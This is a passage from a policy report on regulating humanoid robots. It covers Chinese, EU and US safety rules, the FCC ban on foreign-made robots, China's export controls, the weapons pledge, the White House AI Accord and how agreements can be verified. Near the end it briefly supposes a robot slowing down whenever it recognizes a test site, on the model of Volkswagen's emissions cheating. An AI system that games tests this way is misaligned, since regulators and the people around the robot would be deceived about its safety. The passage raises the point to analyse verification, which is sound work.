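- remind people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on;
- limit excessive emotional companionship and never encourage emotional dependence;
- offer a single control that turns off its emotional mode;
- obtain the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact;
- carry a unique identifier that nobody can alter.

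It would also require encryption of biometric data, automatic protection in private settings and permanent erasure when the robot is scrapped. These rules deal with harms that European machinery law barely covers, such as a lonely person's dependence on a robot, which involves no collision and may be profitable for the manufacturer. But the rules will be hard to test. An inspector can check for a switch in minutes, but would have to follow users for months to find out whether a robot makes them dependent.

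The ethics plan, as Xinhua describes it, contains no limits on force, no stopping distance and no test for falls. A humanoid that identified itself as a robot and asked permission for a hug could still break someone's ribs without violating any of the listed rules. The ministry leaves those dangers to other standards in the group. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists their subjects as mechanical and electrical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and management of the whole machine. Data recording could matter as much as the ethics rules, because investigators can't reconstruct an accident without it.

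Stan also reports that UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, which together made about three-quarters of the humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, are helping to draft the ethics standard. Large makers could therefore write this standard, like ISO's, to suit their own robots.

A separate set of guidelines covers research and development. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), the science ministry wants people to be able to suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operation when necessary. This leaves open how to stop a two-legged robot without making it fall.

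### How long China's rules may take

AiSeek's *China's humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026) gives each of the nine standards an 18-month cycle. AiSeek's summary is the only source for that figure, but it is plausible because the first six standards took about as long. The Beijing government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) announced the start of what appears to be the same series in April 2025, and regulators released the standards in October 2026. Makers then had five and a half months before the standards took effect. On that schedule, mandatory rules approved in early 2027 would apply from about the start of 2029.

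In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Shaoshan Liu (2026) uses "governance lag" to mean the delay between a measurable change in deployment and an effective institutional response. In Liu's account, the lag ends when an enforceable obligation changes; a public statement or an early consultation is not enough. China has noticed the problem sooner than most countries but, by that test, has not yet responded to it.

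Victims in China can sue without waiting for the new standards, because the Civil Code makes producers liable for defective products. Courts can add punitive damages if a producer knowingly sold a defective product that killed or seriously injured someone.

### The United States

No federal agency has to approve the safety of a humanoid robot before an American company sells it. A robot with Wi-Fi needs authorization from the Federal Communications Commission, but that concerns its radio signals.

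The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers, not robot makers. It has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules about guarding machines and cutting their power during repairs, and on employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. A published industry standard can help OSHA prove that a hazard is "recognized", so the lack of one for balancing robots makes enforcement harder. In 2025 the maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550, less than the price of one NEO robot.

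Injured workers can usually claim compensation from their employer's insurance but can't sue the employer. They can sue the robot's maker, so product liability puts more pressure on makers than OSHA does.

For household robots, the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls and write mandatory rules, but by law it must rely on voluntary standards where these work and companies follow them. It has no rule for humanoids. A maker that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it within 24 hours. The maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations is about $17 million, which could bankrupt a startup but would be a minor expense for Tesla.

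Most of the other rules come from state law. In most states, a maker is liable for injuries from a defective product even if the maker was careful. Two California laws have been in force since January 2026. One stops companies from defending themselves by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. The other requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial whenever a reasonable person might be misled. This second law could apply to a humanoid sold as a companion, so California already has a narrow version of what China is planning. Many states also limit the weight or speed of sidewalk delivery robots, but legislators wrote those limits for small wheeled machines.

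The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people harmed by them sue the developers under federal law. This would matter most for companies that supply a robot's AI model but don't make the robot, since American courts have often hesitated to treat software alone as a product. Bills on humanoid robots mainly concern Chinese suppliers. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

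### The three systems compared

The delays in the table are rough estimates for a home humanoid, counted from the day the maker considers it ready.

| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required before sale | Risk assessment, technical file and declaration of conformity | General product rules now, with humanoid standards planned | No federal safety evidence specific to humanoids |
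| Who checks | Usually the maker, with an outside body for some machine-learning safety functions | Market regulators, once the mandatory standards apply | Customers and insurers, then agencies and courts after an accident |
| Likely delay | A few months, longer with an outside examination | Little now, perhaps several months from about 2029 | Almost none |
| Main weakness | No complete standard for walking robots | Physical safety rules still unwritten | Little protection if the maker can't pay |

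Europe's system is stricter than the American one mainly because it requires manufacturers to write a risk assessment before the sale. An inspector can later compare the assessment with what happened, and a court can count a missing one against the manufacturer. In the United States, the public knows about Figure's disputed safety roadmap only because an engineer sued.

Liu points out that none of these systems makes companies regularly report where their robots work and what they do there. The EU requires manufacturers to notify authorities of serious accidents involving consumer products. But without knowing how many hours the robots work, regulators can't tell whether a new rule has made accidents rarer.

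### Industry's objections

Many companies complain that European rules cost too much and take effect before anyone can explain how to follow them. Raposo (2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*) agrees that the AI Act overregulates, and regards the Omnibus as mostly cosmetic, a way for Brussels to delay. The complaint about timing is fair, because a team designing a humanoid now for sale in late 2028 has to guess what the Commission's rules will require, and a wrong guess could mean replacing hardware.

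The complaint that regulation is excessive is weaker for robots, because the Omnibus gave machinery makers much of what they wanted. Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that it gave them too much. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a person, so the emergency brake never engages and no record shows why. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards before 2028, but Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. The Machinery Regulation already requires the forklift to have reliable control systems, but the AI Act's more detailed duties on training data, oversight and monitoring won't apply to it before 2028.

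Small companies have a stronger claim to relief from paperwork, and the Omnibus lets them use a simplified quality management system. Governments should be much more careful about exempting them from tests. Liability fails to restrain a startup with $30 million, so if the startup also skips the approval rules, neither protects its customers. A government that wants to help startups could pay for a shared test site.

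Agility argues for voluntary standards partly as a way to keep up with China. But American makers already face almost no approval requirements and still ship far fewer humanoids than their Chinese rivals, so light regulation hasn't been enough to put them ahead. Strict rules could still do harm, since a startup could run out of cash while waiting for an inspection.

An approval rule binds imported robots as well as domestic ones, so some makers' fear that strict rules at home would lose them the market to foreign competitors is mostly wrong for the home market. Abroad, the effect depends on how the home country's law treats exports. Chinese law lets the parties to a contract set the technical requirements for exported goods, so even after the mandatory standards take effect, a Chinese maker could sell robots that don't meet them to any country whose own rules allow it.

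## Rivalry between the United States and China over robots

A government can speed up deployment without relaxing any safety rule. It can include robots in a national plan, subsidize them, buy them or keep foreign makers out of its market. China has mostly used plans, subsidies and purchases, while the United States has mostly restricted who can sell robots in its market.

### China's plans, money and worry about a bubble

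In November 2023 China's industry ministry called for mass production of humanoid robots by 2025. A 2025 proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, included embodied AI in China's long-term industrial planning for the first time, and the plan's 2026 outline named it a new source of growth (Zhang, 2026, *China leading in global robotics race, but opportunities for China-US cooperation exist*). Provincial officials and state banks look to such plans when they decide what to fund.

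The Chinese government both funds robotics and buys robots. In March 2025 it announced a state-backed fund for robotics, AI and other advanced technologies, which it expected to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years. Reuters found that government purchases of humanoids and related technology rose from 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million in 2024. The 2024 total is only about $30 million, but it matters in an industry with so few paying customers. Government data centers are still among the main buyers, so China's shipment figures partly reflect public policy.

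By November 2025, China's own planning agency had counted more than 150 makers of humanoid robots and warned that near-identical products could flood the market and squeeze out research. This could also affect safety, since makers with few sales struggle to pay for testing. According to a bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion center, China's commerce ministry rejects foreign complaints about "so-called overcapacity" and says its subsidies are open to all kinds of companies on equal terms.

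China has kept its market fairly open to foreign robots. Its 2026 tariff schedule created a category for "intelligent bionic robots" with a standard import duty of zero, according to Pandaily's *China Adds Multiple New Robot Tariff Codes in 2026 Tariff Adjustment* (2025). This openness does little harm to Chinese makers, since hardly any foreign rival can match their prices.

The United States has never had a national robotics strategy, according to Jeff Burnstein, president of the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the main American robotics trade group. Private investors have funded most of the country's push into robotics. The federal government has concentrated on imports, starting with a trade investigation into foreign robots and industrial machinery in September 2025. On July 22, 2026, the House of Representatives passed a defense bill that would stop the Pentagon from buying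 humanoid robots made by foreign adversaries, including China, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List*.

### The Covered List decision

On July 28 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended its Covered List, a register of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security, to "advanced robotic devices" made abroad (FCC 2026). Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it. A group of agencies convened by the White House made the security judgment and sent it to the FCC on July 27, and the law then required the FCC to add the devices to the list.

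Allen, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*, set out the definition. It covers a mobile machine that

- can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground;
- works at a distance from its operator, on commands or sensor data;
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station;
- has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as movement or data collection.

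The definition excludes fixed industrial arms, surgical robots, prostheses, mobility aids, drones and certain connected vehicles. It is otherwise broad enough to include robot vacuum cleaners (Hawkins, 2026, *New FCC Ban Is Coming For Your Robot Vacuum Cleaners Right Now*).

A robot counts as "foreign-produced" unless its maker builds it in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the cost of all its components. If a company assembles a humanoid in California from $12,000 of parts, $5,000 of them from abroad, the robot counts as foreign because the domestic share is only 58%. The rule names no country, and Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes it as widely understood to target China. But it also applies to Japanese and European makers, and to American ones that buy too many Chinese motors.

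The block applies only to new models. According to the FCC fact sheet, shops can still import and sell models that the FCC had already authorized, owners can keep using their robots, and the federal government can buy any robots it chooses. Companies may also import small batches of prototypes for development and testing, but not for sale. The Chinese law firm Han Kun argues that the measure will harm companies more than ordinary trade controls do, because it closes the whole commercial market to a company's next product. This is a serious problem for robot makers because they replace their models every year or two.

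### Do the security reasons hold up?

The determination gives two reasons. The first is dependence on foreign suppliers. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* reports the concern that a handful of countries increasingly make the world's actuators (the motor units that drive a robot's joints), grippers, batteries and sensors. The second is that somebody could take control of a networked robot or use it to spy on Americans.

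Good evidence supports the second worry. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that, besides the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots, the determination cites a weakness discovered in early 2026 that gave outsiders access to thousands of home robots, including live video, sound and room maps. The determination also cites a 2025 report of a possible built-in backdoor in four-legged robots. Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* identifies this as a hidden connection in Unitree's Go1 to a cloud service in China. Researchers later found it running on networks at MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo.

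The rule is a poor response to this evidence because it restricts robots based on where companies build them and buy their parts, and doesn't require security tests. An American robot with the same mistake in its Bluetooth setup could still go on sale, while a secure Swedish one would need an exemption. Older authorized models can stay on the market even if researchers have already shown how to break into them. The rule makes more sense as a way to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, a problem that security patches can't fix.

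### Exemptions and updates

A maker can apply to the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, for a "conditional approval" that takes its robot off the list. According to Allen and colleagues, the maker must disclose its owners, a detailed list of parts and their origins, who controls the software updates, and why it doesn't build the robot in the United States. It must also submit a dated plan for moving production there and report on progress every quarter. They mention no application requirements concerning falls, contact forces or emergency stops.

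According to the FCC, the first robots approved were four models from Husqvarna, a Swedish company best known for lawn mowers and chainsaws, in September. Four more rounds of approvals had followed by December 2, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Addition of foreign produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* (2026). The ban is therefore becoming a licensing system in which companies can win approval by promising to build factories in the United States.

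The listing alone would have blocked security patches for robots already in people's homes, because under rules in force since December 2025, a company can't make even minor changes to a device once it is on the list. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), published on the same day as the listing, allows software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least January 1, 2029. The waiver mentions patches and compatibility fixes, but it is unclear whether it would also cover an update that lets a robot work unsupervised.

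A family that buys an older model in December 2028 could lose its security updates within weeks. The FCC will probably extend the waiver, since it has already moved a similar deadline for drones from 2027 to 2029.

Hardware is harder to fix. The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the FCC first allowed physical changes to an already authorized robot in October 2026, through an individual waiver. This appears to be the waiver for Intel's foreign-made factory robots that TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* describes. A foreign maker that discovers a weak emergency-stop circuit may need the same kind of waiver before selling a corrected version.

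### China's export licenses

China's commerce ministry called the American measure protectionism disguised as national security and threatened to respond, according to Dao Insights' *US blocks new foreign-made humanoid robots*. In early August, the ministry tightened controls on exports of drone-related goods to the United States and took measures against several American organizations. Chinese certification bodies also stopped using their American partners for follow-up factory inspections, according to another bulletin from the Shenzhen center.

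On November 30 China announced export controls on robots themselves. From December 29, 2026, exporters will need a license for any legged robot that reaches at least one of the thresholds in Announcement No. 63, wherever the buyer is.

| Property | Robots that walk on feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight at rated load, with battery | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
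| Weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Works stably in extreme temperatures | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below |
| Radio or satellite communication | Any | Any |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Highest climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

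The Chinese word for "radio" here normally means a radio set, not Wi-Fi, which almost every robot has. Unitree's four-legged B2 weighs only about 60 kilograms, but it would need a license because its advertised top speed is 6 meters per second (21.6 kilometers per hour).

The announcement mostly exempts humanoid hardware. It excludes robots with one or two legs unless they can join together into a controlled machine, so a 100-kilogram humanoid can leave China without a hardware license. The rule for joints covers only integrated joints that are designed specifically for the controlled robots and produce more than 200 newton-meters of torque and more than 100 newton-meters per kilogram. Holding 20 kilograms at the end of a one-meter arm takes about 200 newton-meters, and a joint with that much torque would have to weigh less than 2 kilograms to exceed the second threshold.

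The controls on software and know-how are much wider and include humanoids. They apply to operating systems, simulators, cloud platforms, and systems for collecting data and training models, if these are designed specifically for legged robots of any type. The list of controlled technologies includes dexterous hands, sensors, navigation, task planning and human-robot interaction. Under this announcement, a Chinese company can therefore export a finished hand without a license, but needs one to export the technology behind it. Motion control has an exemption for basic research.

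The announcement leaves unclear whether the operating system installed on an exported humanoid counts as a separate export, and whether a manufacturer needs a license to send an update to an American customer. If updates do need a license, Chinese officials could delay the security patches that the FCC made an exception to allow.

China says it is controlling exports of certain legged robots because armies can use them for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The commerce ministry says it will approve applications that meet the requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 interprets the thresholds for control as excluding light civilian robots. According to Stan's *China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December* (2026), exporters must still declare the specifications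 of uncontrolled robots that come close to a threshold, and customs can hold a shipment while it checks.

### What has changed so far

By early December, the American ban showed little sign of having slowed the industry worldwide. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, about 45% more than the quarterly average of roughly 11,000 in the first half of the year. Most robots went to Chinese buyers anyway, and models the FCC had already authorized could still enter the United States. The ban also began four weeks into the quarter, so its effect on new models would hardly show yet.

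Investors stayed interested too. Hamamoto reports in *The day humanoids stop selling in the US* that Unitree listed in Shanghai three weeks after the ban at a value of about 61 billion yuan (roughly $8.5 billion). Stan reports that the company's shares fell by as much as 9.2% after China announced its own export controls. The fall reflects what investors expect and doesn't show that any customer has lost a robot.

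Nobody has published evidence that either country's measure has made robots safer or more dangerous. China's licenses haven't started, and without accident rates from before the ban, later figures would have no baseline.

### What might happen to pace and safety

The ban could relieve some pressure on American makers, who no longer have to worry that another $5,900 Chinese humanoid will undercut them at home. They could use the extra time for testing. But Figure and 1X never competed mainly on price, and the ban does not affect their race with each other or their need to deliver before investors lose patience.

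It could also make the two countries more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest race model, safety depends on the number of rivals multiplied by their enmity, so going from five rivals to four helps only if enmity rises by less than a quarter. The model is too crude to predict what will happen with robots, but it shows how easily more hostility could cancel the benefit of fewer competitors.

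Losing suppliers is a more concrete problem. In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for Tesla's Optimus cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and would cost about $131,000 without them. In April 2025 Elon Musk said that Chinese restrictions on rare-earth magnets had already affected Optimus production. A company that replaces its actuators also has to repeat its tests on stopping distance and falls, and one short of cash may be tempted to assume that the new part behaves like the old one.

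Researchers could also lose access to Chinese robots. American software developers rely heavily on them to develop embodied AI, according to Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026). Safety researchers rely on them too. The Siemens engineers who examined why humanoids fail certification used a Unitree G1, and outside researchers found the Bluetooth flaw by examining robots they could obtain. If the newest Chinese models never reach American laboratories, fewer people will look for their faults, even though those models will still work among the public in China and probably in Europe.

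Finally, safety rules in the two markets could diverge. A Chinese maker that can't sell new models in the United States has less reason to design for American customers' tests. Equally strict Chinese requirements would largely make up for this, but China has not yet written its mandatory rules on physical safety.

Manufacturing Dive found experts divided on the ban's overall outcome but hopeful that it would help domestic supply. They made these predictions within days of the decision, and no new American factory has yet confirmed them.

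### Does a race with China require fast deployment?

The argument for speed is that a lead in robots grows, because robots at work collect data, the data improve the models, and better models help sell more robots. According to Zhang, Burnstein said in Beijing in August 2026 that robots learn from the work they do, and that this gives China an advantage. Large factories also bring down costs and could produce military machines in a war. A country that falls far behind might have to buy its robots, and the motors inside them, from a rival that can stop selling.

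China clearly leads in hardware. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids for the first half of 2026, fewer than Counterpoint did, and attributed more than 97% of them to Chinese makers, according to Zhang. China also has the parts suppliers. Burnstein thinks the United States is still ahead in AI and software, though this is less certain than it was. In January 2026 the Chinese startup Spirit AI overtook the American company Physical Intelligence on RoboChallenge, a test that another Chinese startup helped set up. RoboChallenge uses real robot arms fixed to a table, so one ranking on it doesn't show who has the better model for a humanoid working in a kitchen.

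China deploys more humanoid robots than any other country, but its lead in practical use is smaller than its lead in shipments, because most of these robots still go to laboratories, classrooms, stages and data centers. Manufacturers learn very little about tasks like unloading a truck from robots that dance. Matching China's shipment numbers is therefore the wrong target if the United States wants useful robots.

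People who argue for speed also tend to conflate building faster with testing less. Makers outside China shipped fewer than 600 humanoids in those six months. Even if they had doubled their output by skipping every safety test, Chinese makers would still have shipped about 16 times as many. China's advantage comes from suppliers, factories and more than a decade of planning, and an American startup can't make up for that by putting a robot into homes six months early. Public money for motors and factories would do far more, without reducing safety testing.

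The US government has put increasing domestic production and reducing dependence on China ahead of deploying robots quickly. The Covered List decision keeps the cheapest new humanoids out of American workplaces and laboratories, so in the short run the United States will probably have fewer robots at work and less data from them. That may be a reasonable trade, but an official who defends it can't also claim that a few months of testing would delay deployment too much.

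The rivalry argument is stronger for the military, where being second could get people killed, and for parts that a supplier might withhold in a crisis. It is weakest for household robots, because if a Chinese company sells the first humanoid that can do laundry, American families will be able to buy a better one a year later.

### The case for cooperating on safety standards

Burnstein told reporters in Beijing that the two countries could still work together, above all on global safety standards. He has an interest in saying so, since 40 to 50 of A3's nearly 1,500 members are Chinese companies and he was a guest at China's main robot fair. Global Times, which published the interview, is also state-run. But his proposal is still sensible. Robots fall in the same way in both countries, and an agreed method for measuring falls would reveal very little about how to build a better robot. Chinese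 makers have most of the humanoids, so they also have most of the experience of what goes wrong.

Trade controls can unintentionally hinder work on standards. After the United States restricted exports to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, some American engineers held back in standards meetings that Huawei attended because they weren't sure what they could legally say. The Commerce Department wrote an exception for standards work in 2020 and widened it in 2022. Chinese engineers could soon face the same doubt, since Announcement No. 63 controls technology for motion control and human-robot interaction, and its research exemption doesn't mention standards. China could remove that doubt with a similar exception, with almost no harm to its security.

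## Agreements to hold back: pledges, accords and how they are enforced

Robot makers and governments could also promise each other to hold back, for example by keeping weapons off their robots or by delaying unsupervised work in homes. Courts don't enforce most such promises, so each party keeps its word only as long as it benefits from doing so. Whether it benefits depends on how much it would gain by cheating and how soon the others would find out.

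### When a promise lasts

Suppose two makers decide every quarter whether to hold back. While both do, each earns *R* per quarter. A maker that secretly cheats earns a larger amount, *T*. Once the other maker discovers the cheating, the agreement ends for good and both earn *P*, which is less than *R*. A dollar next quarter is worth δ dollars today, where δ is between 0 and 1.

A maker that always keeps the agreement earns *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). If cheating goes unnoticed for *k* quarters, the cheater earns *T* in each of them and *P* afterwards, for a total of [*T*(1 − δ^*k*) + *P*δ^*k*]/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when

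δ^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. So δ must be at least 0.50 if the cheating is discovered after one quarter, 0.79 after three quarters and 0.94 after three years.

Ordinary interest rates would put δ at about 0.98 per quarter, but it is lower for a company that may not survive to collect its later profits. A startup with a 30% chance of running out of money each quarter has a δ of about 0.7. It would keep the agreement if the other maker noticed cheating after one quarter, but not after two, because 0.7² is only 0.49.

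The agreement can hold even if inspectors miss some cheaters. With these payoffs, the probability *q* of catching a cheater each quarter must be at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 5% for a rich maker with a δ of 0.95 but 43% for the startup. Inspectors should therefore spend most of their time on companies that are short of money.

Threatening to end the agreement for good if anyone cheats is a strong deterrent, but it means a single mistaken report of cheating can end the agreement too. If such a report comes up in 5% of quarters, the agreement lasts only five years on average, even if nobody cheats. With a temporary punishment, the agreement would survive these mistakes, but the threat would deter cheating less.

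### The 2022 pledge against armed robots

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised not to weaponize their general-purpose mobile robots or the software that runs them, adding, "we will not support others to do so" (Michigan Tech, *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized*, 2022). They were concerned that anyone can buy these robots and that the robots can reach places where people live and work (Fortune, 2022). They also vowed to stop customers from misusing the robots (TweakTown, *Boston Dynamics, other companies say robots should not be weaponized*).

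Some customers had already weaponized their robots. Robotics 24/7's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* mentions videos of unauthorized modifications to robots including Boston Dynamics' Spot. In 2021 an art collective mounted a paintball gun on a Spot.

The signatories made an exception for existing technologies that governments use for defense and policing. They didn't appoint an inspector or agree on a penalty.

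The best-known cases since then involve buyers who armed the robots themselves. In 2023 US Marines test-fired a rocket launcher from a robot dog that appeared to be Unitree's Go1. In May 2024 Chinese soldiers brought a robot dog with a rifle on its back to an exercise in Cambodia. That robot also looked like a Unitree model, though Unitree has denied selling to the Chinese military. This may be true, since an army can buy a cheap robot from a reseller.

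Open Robotics has even less control over its users. It was set up to maintain the Robot Operating System, free software that many robots use. Anyone may download the software for any purpose, and the US Army has sponsored a military version.

Boston Dynamics went further than the pledge by backing a Massachusetts bill to ban armed robots, with an exemption for the military. Such a law would also bind companies that never signed the pledge.

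Unlike the agreement in the model, the pledge isn't enforced by the threat of retaliation. If Unitree armed a robot dog, Agility wouldn't respond by arming its warehouse robots. The pledge has been easy to keep because these companies sell mainly to civilian customers, some of whom would object to weapons. It is therefore weak evidence that they would keep a promise to delay a profitable launch.

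Keeping the promise will cost more in lost sales if armies start ordering humanoids in large numbers. A Chinese robotics developer expects humanoid soldiers within five to ten years, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot soldiers likely only 5-10 years away*.

### Companies that didn't sign, and the UN talks

A year before the pledge, Ghost Robotics, an American company that didn't sign it, showed a robot dog carrying a rifle. The startup Foundation Future Industries markets its Phantom humanoid to the US military.

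The Chinese state-backed weapons company Norinco has built a military robot, apparently a humanoid, that crawls under barbed wire and drops a mock explosive charge. ChinaTechNews' *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026) describes footage of it working alongside four-legged "robot wolves". The footage doesn't show whether the robot can act autonomously or how many Norinco has built. The article also reports that El Salvador's president shared a video of a robot dog firing a gun beside Salvadoran soldiers during raids in Haiti in November 2026. It doesn't identify the dog's maker, so readers can't tell from the article whether a signatory's robot was involved.

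Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. The expert group leading the talks needs consensus among more than 120 countries, so a single country can block a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among the three countries opposed. The expert group was due to present its proposals to a review conference in November 2026. No treaty specifically limiting autonomous weapons was in force by early December.

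The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Such a treaty would not cover an armed humanoid that a soldier aims and fires through a headset. This is a large gap, because most of today's humanoids either follow programmed routines or depend on an operator.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Its name is misleading because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The text is under 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

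Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) summarizes what each company promised:

- to monitor what its frontier models (its most capable ones) can do and whether they behave as intended;
- to have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too;
- to have an independent committee of its board oversee the results and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

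That summary lists the risks as cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into computer systems, and doesn't mention robots. The list is open-ended, so a company could decide to monitor physical injuries too. Google, for example, might treat its robot models as frontier models. But an auditor could approve a company's controls without observing a robot in operation.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Tesla, the Musk company that makes humanoid robots, didn't sign, and neither did Figure, 1X, Agility, Boston Dynamics or any Chinese robot maker. Amazon, which has more than a million robots in its warehouses, attended the White House meeting but didn't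 sign, according to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026). The Accord therefore affects robots mainly through Google and Nvidia, which supply AI models for other companies' robots.

On December 3 the companies and the administration agreed on dates. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. It "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that same day, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

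Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no set date by which they must finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor had tested anything. Each company also writes its own minimum standards. The companies don't have to publish what the auditors find, so a rival may have no way of knowing whether the others are keeping their promises. In the model, *k* could be very large.

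Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the steps in it or had promised to. They quote Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself can reduce the harm. Pascal is too pessimistic about audits, which can find mistakes that a company would want to fix anyway. But he is right that the Accord doesn't change what a company gains by moving faster.

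In May 2024 the UK government announced that 16 AI companies, including one from China, had agreed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. Each company decided what "sufficiently" meant, so its rivals could hardly prove that it had broken the agreement.

### What a model of the Accord predicts

Gan applies a model of three racing AI labs to the Accord. At the start, the labs use 50% of their computing power to make their models more capable and 5% for safety research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share to 25%, the labs would respond by raising their capability share to 75%, and the risk would fall only to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a common limit on capability research, the risk would fall to about 4%.

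The model's exact numbers are not very reliable because it leaves out income from current customers. Its labs can therefore put 25% of their computing power into safety and 75% into capability, leaving none to serve customers. A robot maker can't ignore its customers that way. But the basic mechanism is plausible for robots. If better brakes make a humanoid safer, its maker may use some of the improvement to let it walk faster or work with less supervision.

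Gan also estimates that if one lab alone cuts its capability research to the level that would be best for all three together, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. A voluntary promise by all three to limit their speed wouldn't last either, since each could gain by speeding up again.

One company's restraint would probably achieve even less in robotics, where makers face few shared dangers. A robot maker that holds back leaves customers to its rivals and gives those rivals no new reason to be careful.

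In Gan's model, labs also slow down to the common pace if each immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable, because then none can get ahead. This would work less well for robots, because makers would still compete on factories, suppliers and prices even if they published all their software.

### Agreements between governments

On November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain plans to seek during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. For robots, disclosing incidents would probably help most, because so little is known about how often they injure people.

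The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Officials could use it to warn each other about a flaw that lets attackers control thousands of robots. But Trump said a few days later that he hadn't wanted to do anything with China, because the United States was ahead. The United States is far behind in humanoid hardware, so this reasoning doesn't justify refusing to cooperate on robots.

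### What inspectors could check

Inspectors can count large objects as they leave a factory. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors kept watch outside a missile plant in each other's country for 13 years. Humanoid robots are smaller than missiles, but their makers also need large factories and buy motors in quantities that suppliers record.

Public counts are far too rough for this purpose. The research institute MERICS puts China's 2025 production at 12,870 humanoids, according to ChinaTechNews, while the industry ministry's figure is about 20,000. Inspectors at factory gates could settle most of that difference if the parties had agreed on what counts as a humanoid.

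Software is much harder to check. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognize an emissions test and make the engine run cleaner during it. Researchers discovered the excess pollution by measuring exhaust on real roads. A humanoid could move slowly whenever it recognized a test site. If cheating goes unnoticed for six years, δ must be at least 0.89 per year under the model's payoffs, and many startups would fall short of that.

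The delays in the table are rough guesses.

| Promise | How to check it | How a maker could cheat | Delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of robots | Count them at the factory and compare serial numbers and motor purchases | Build some under another brand | Weeks to months |
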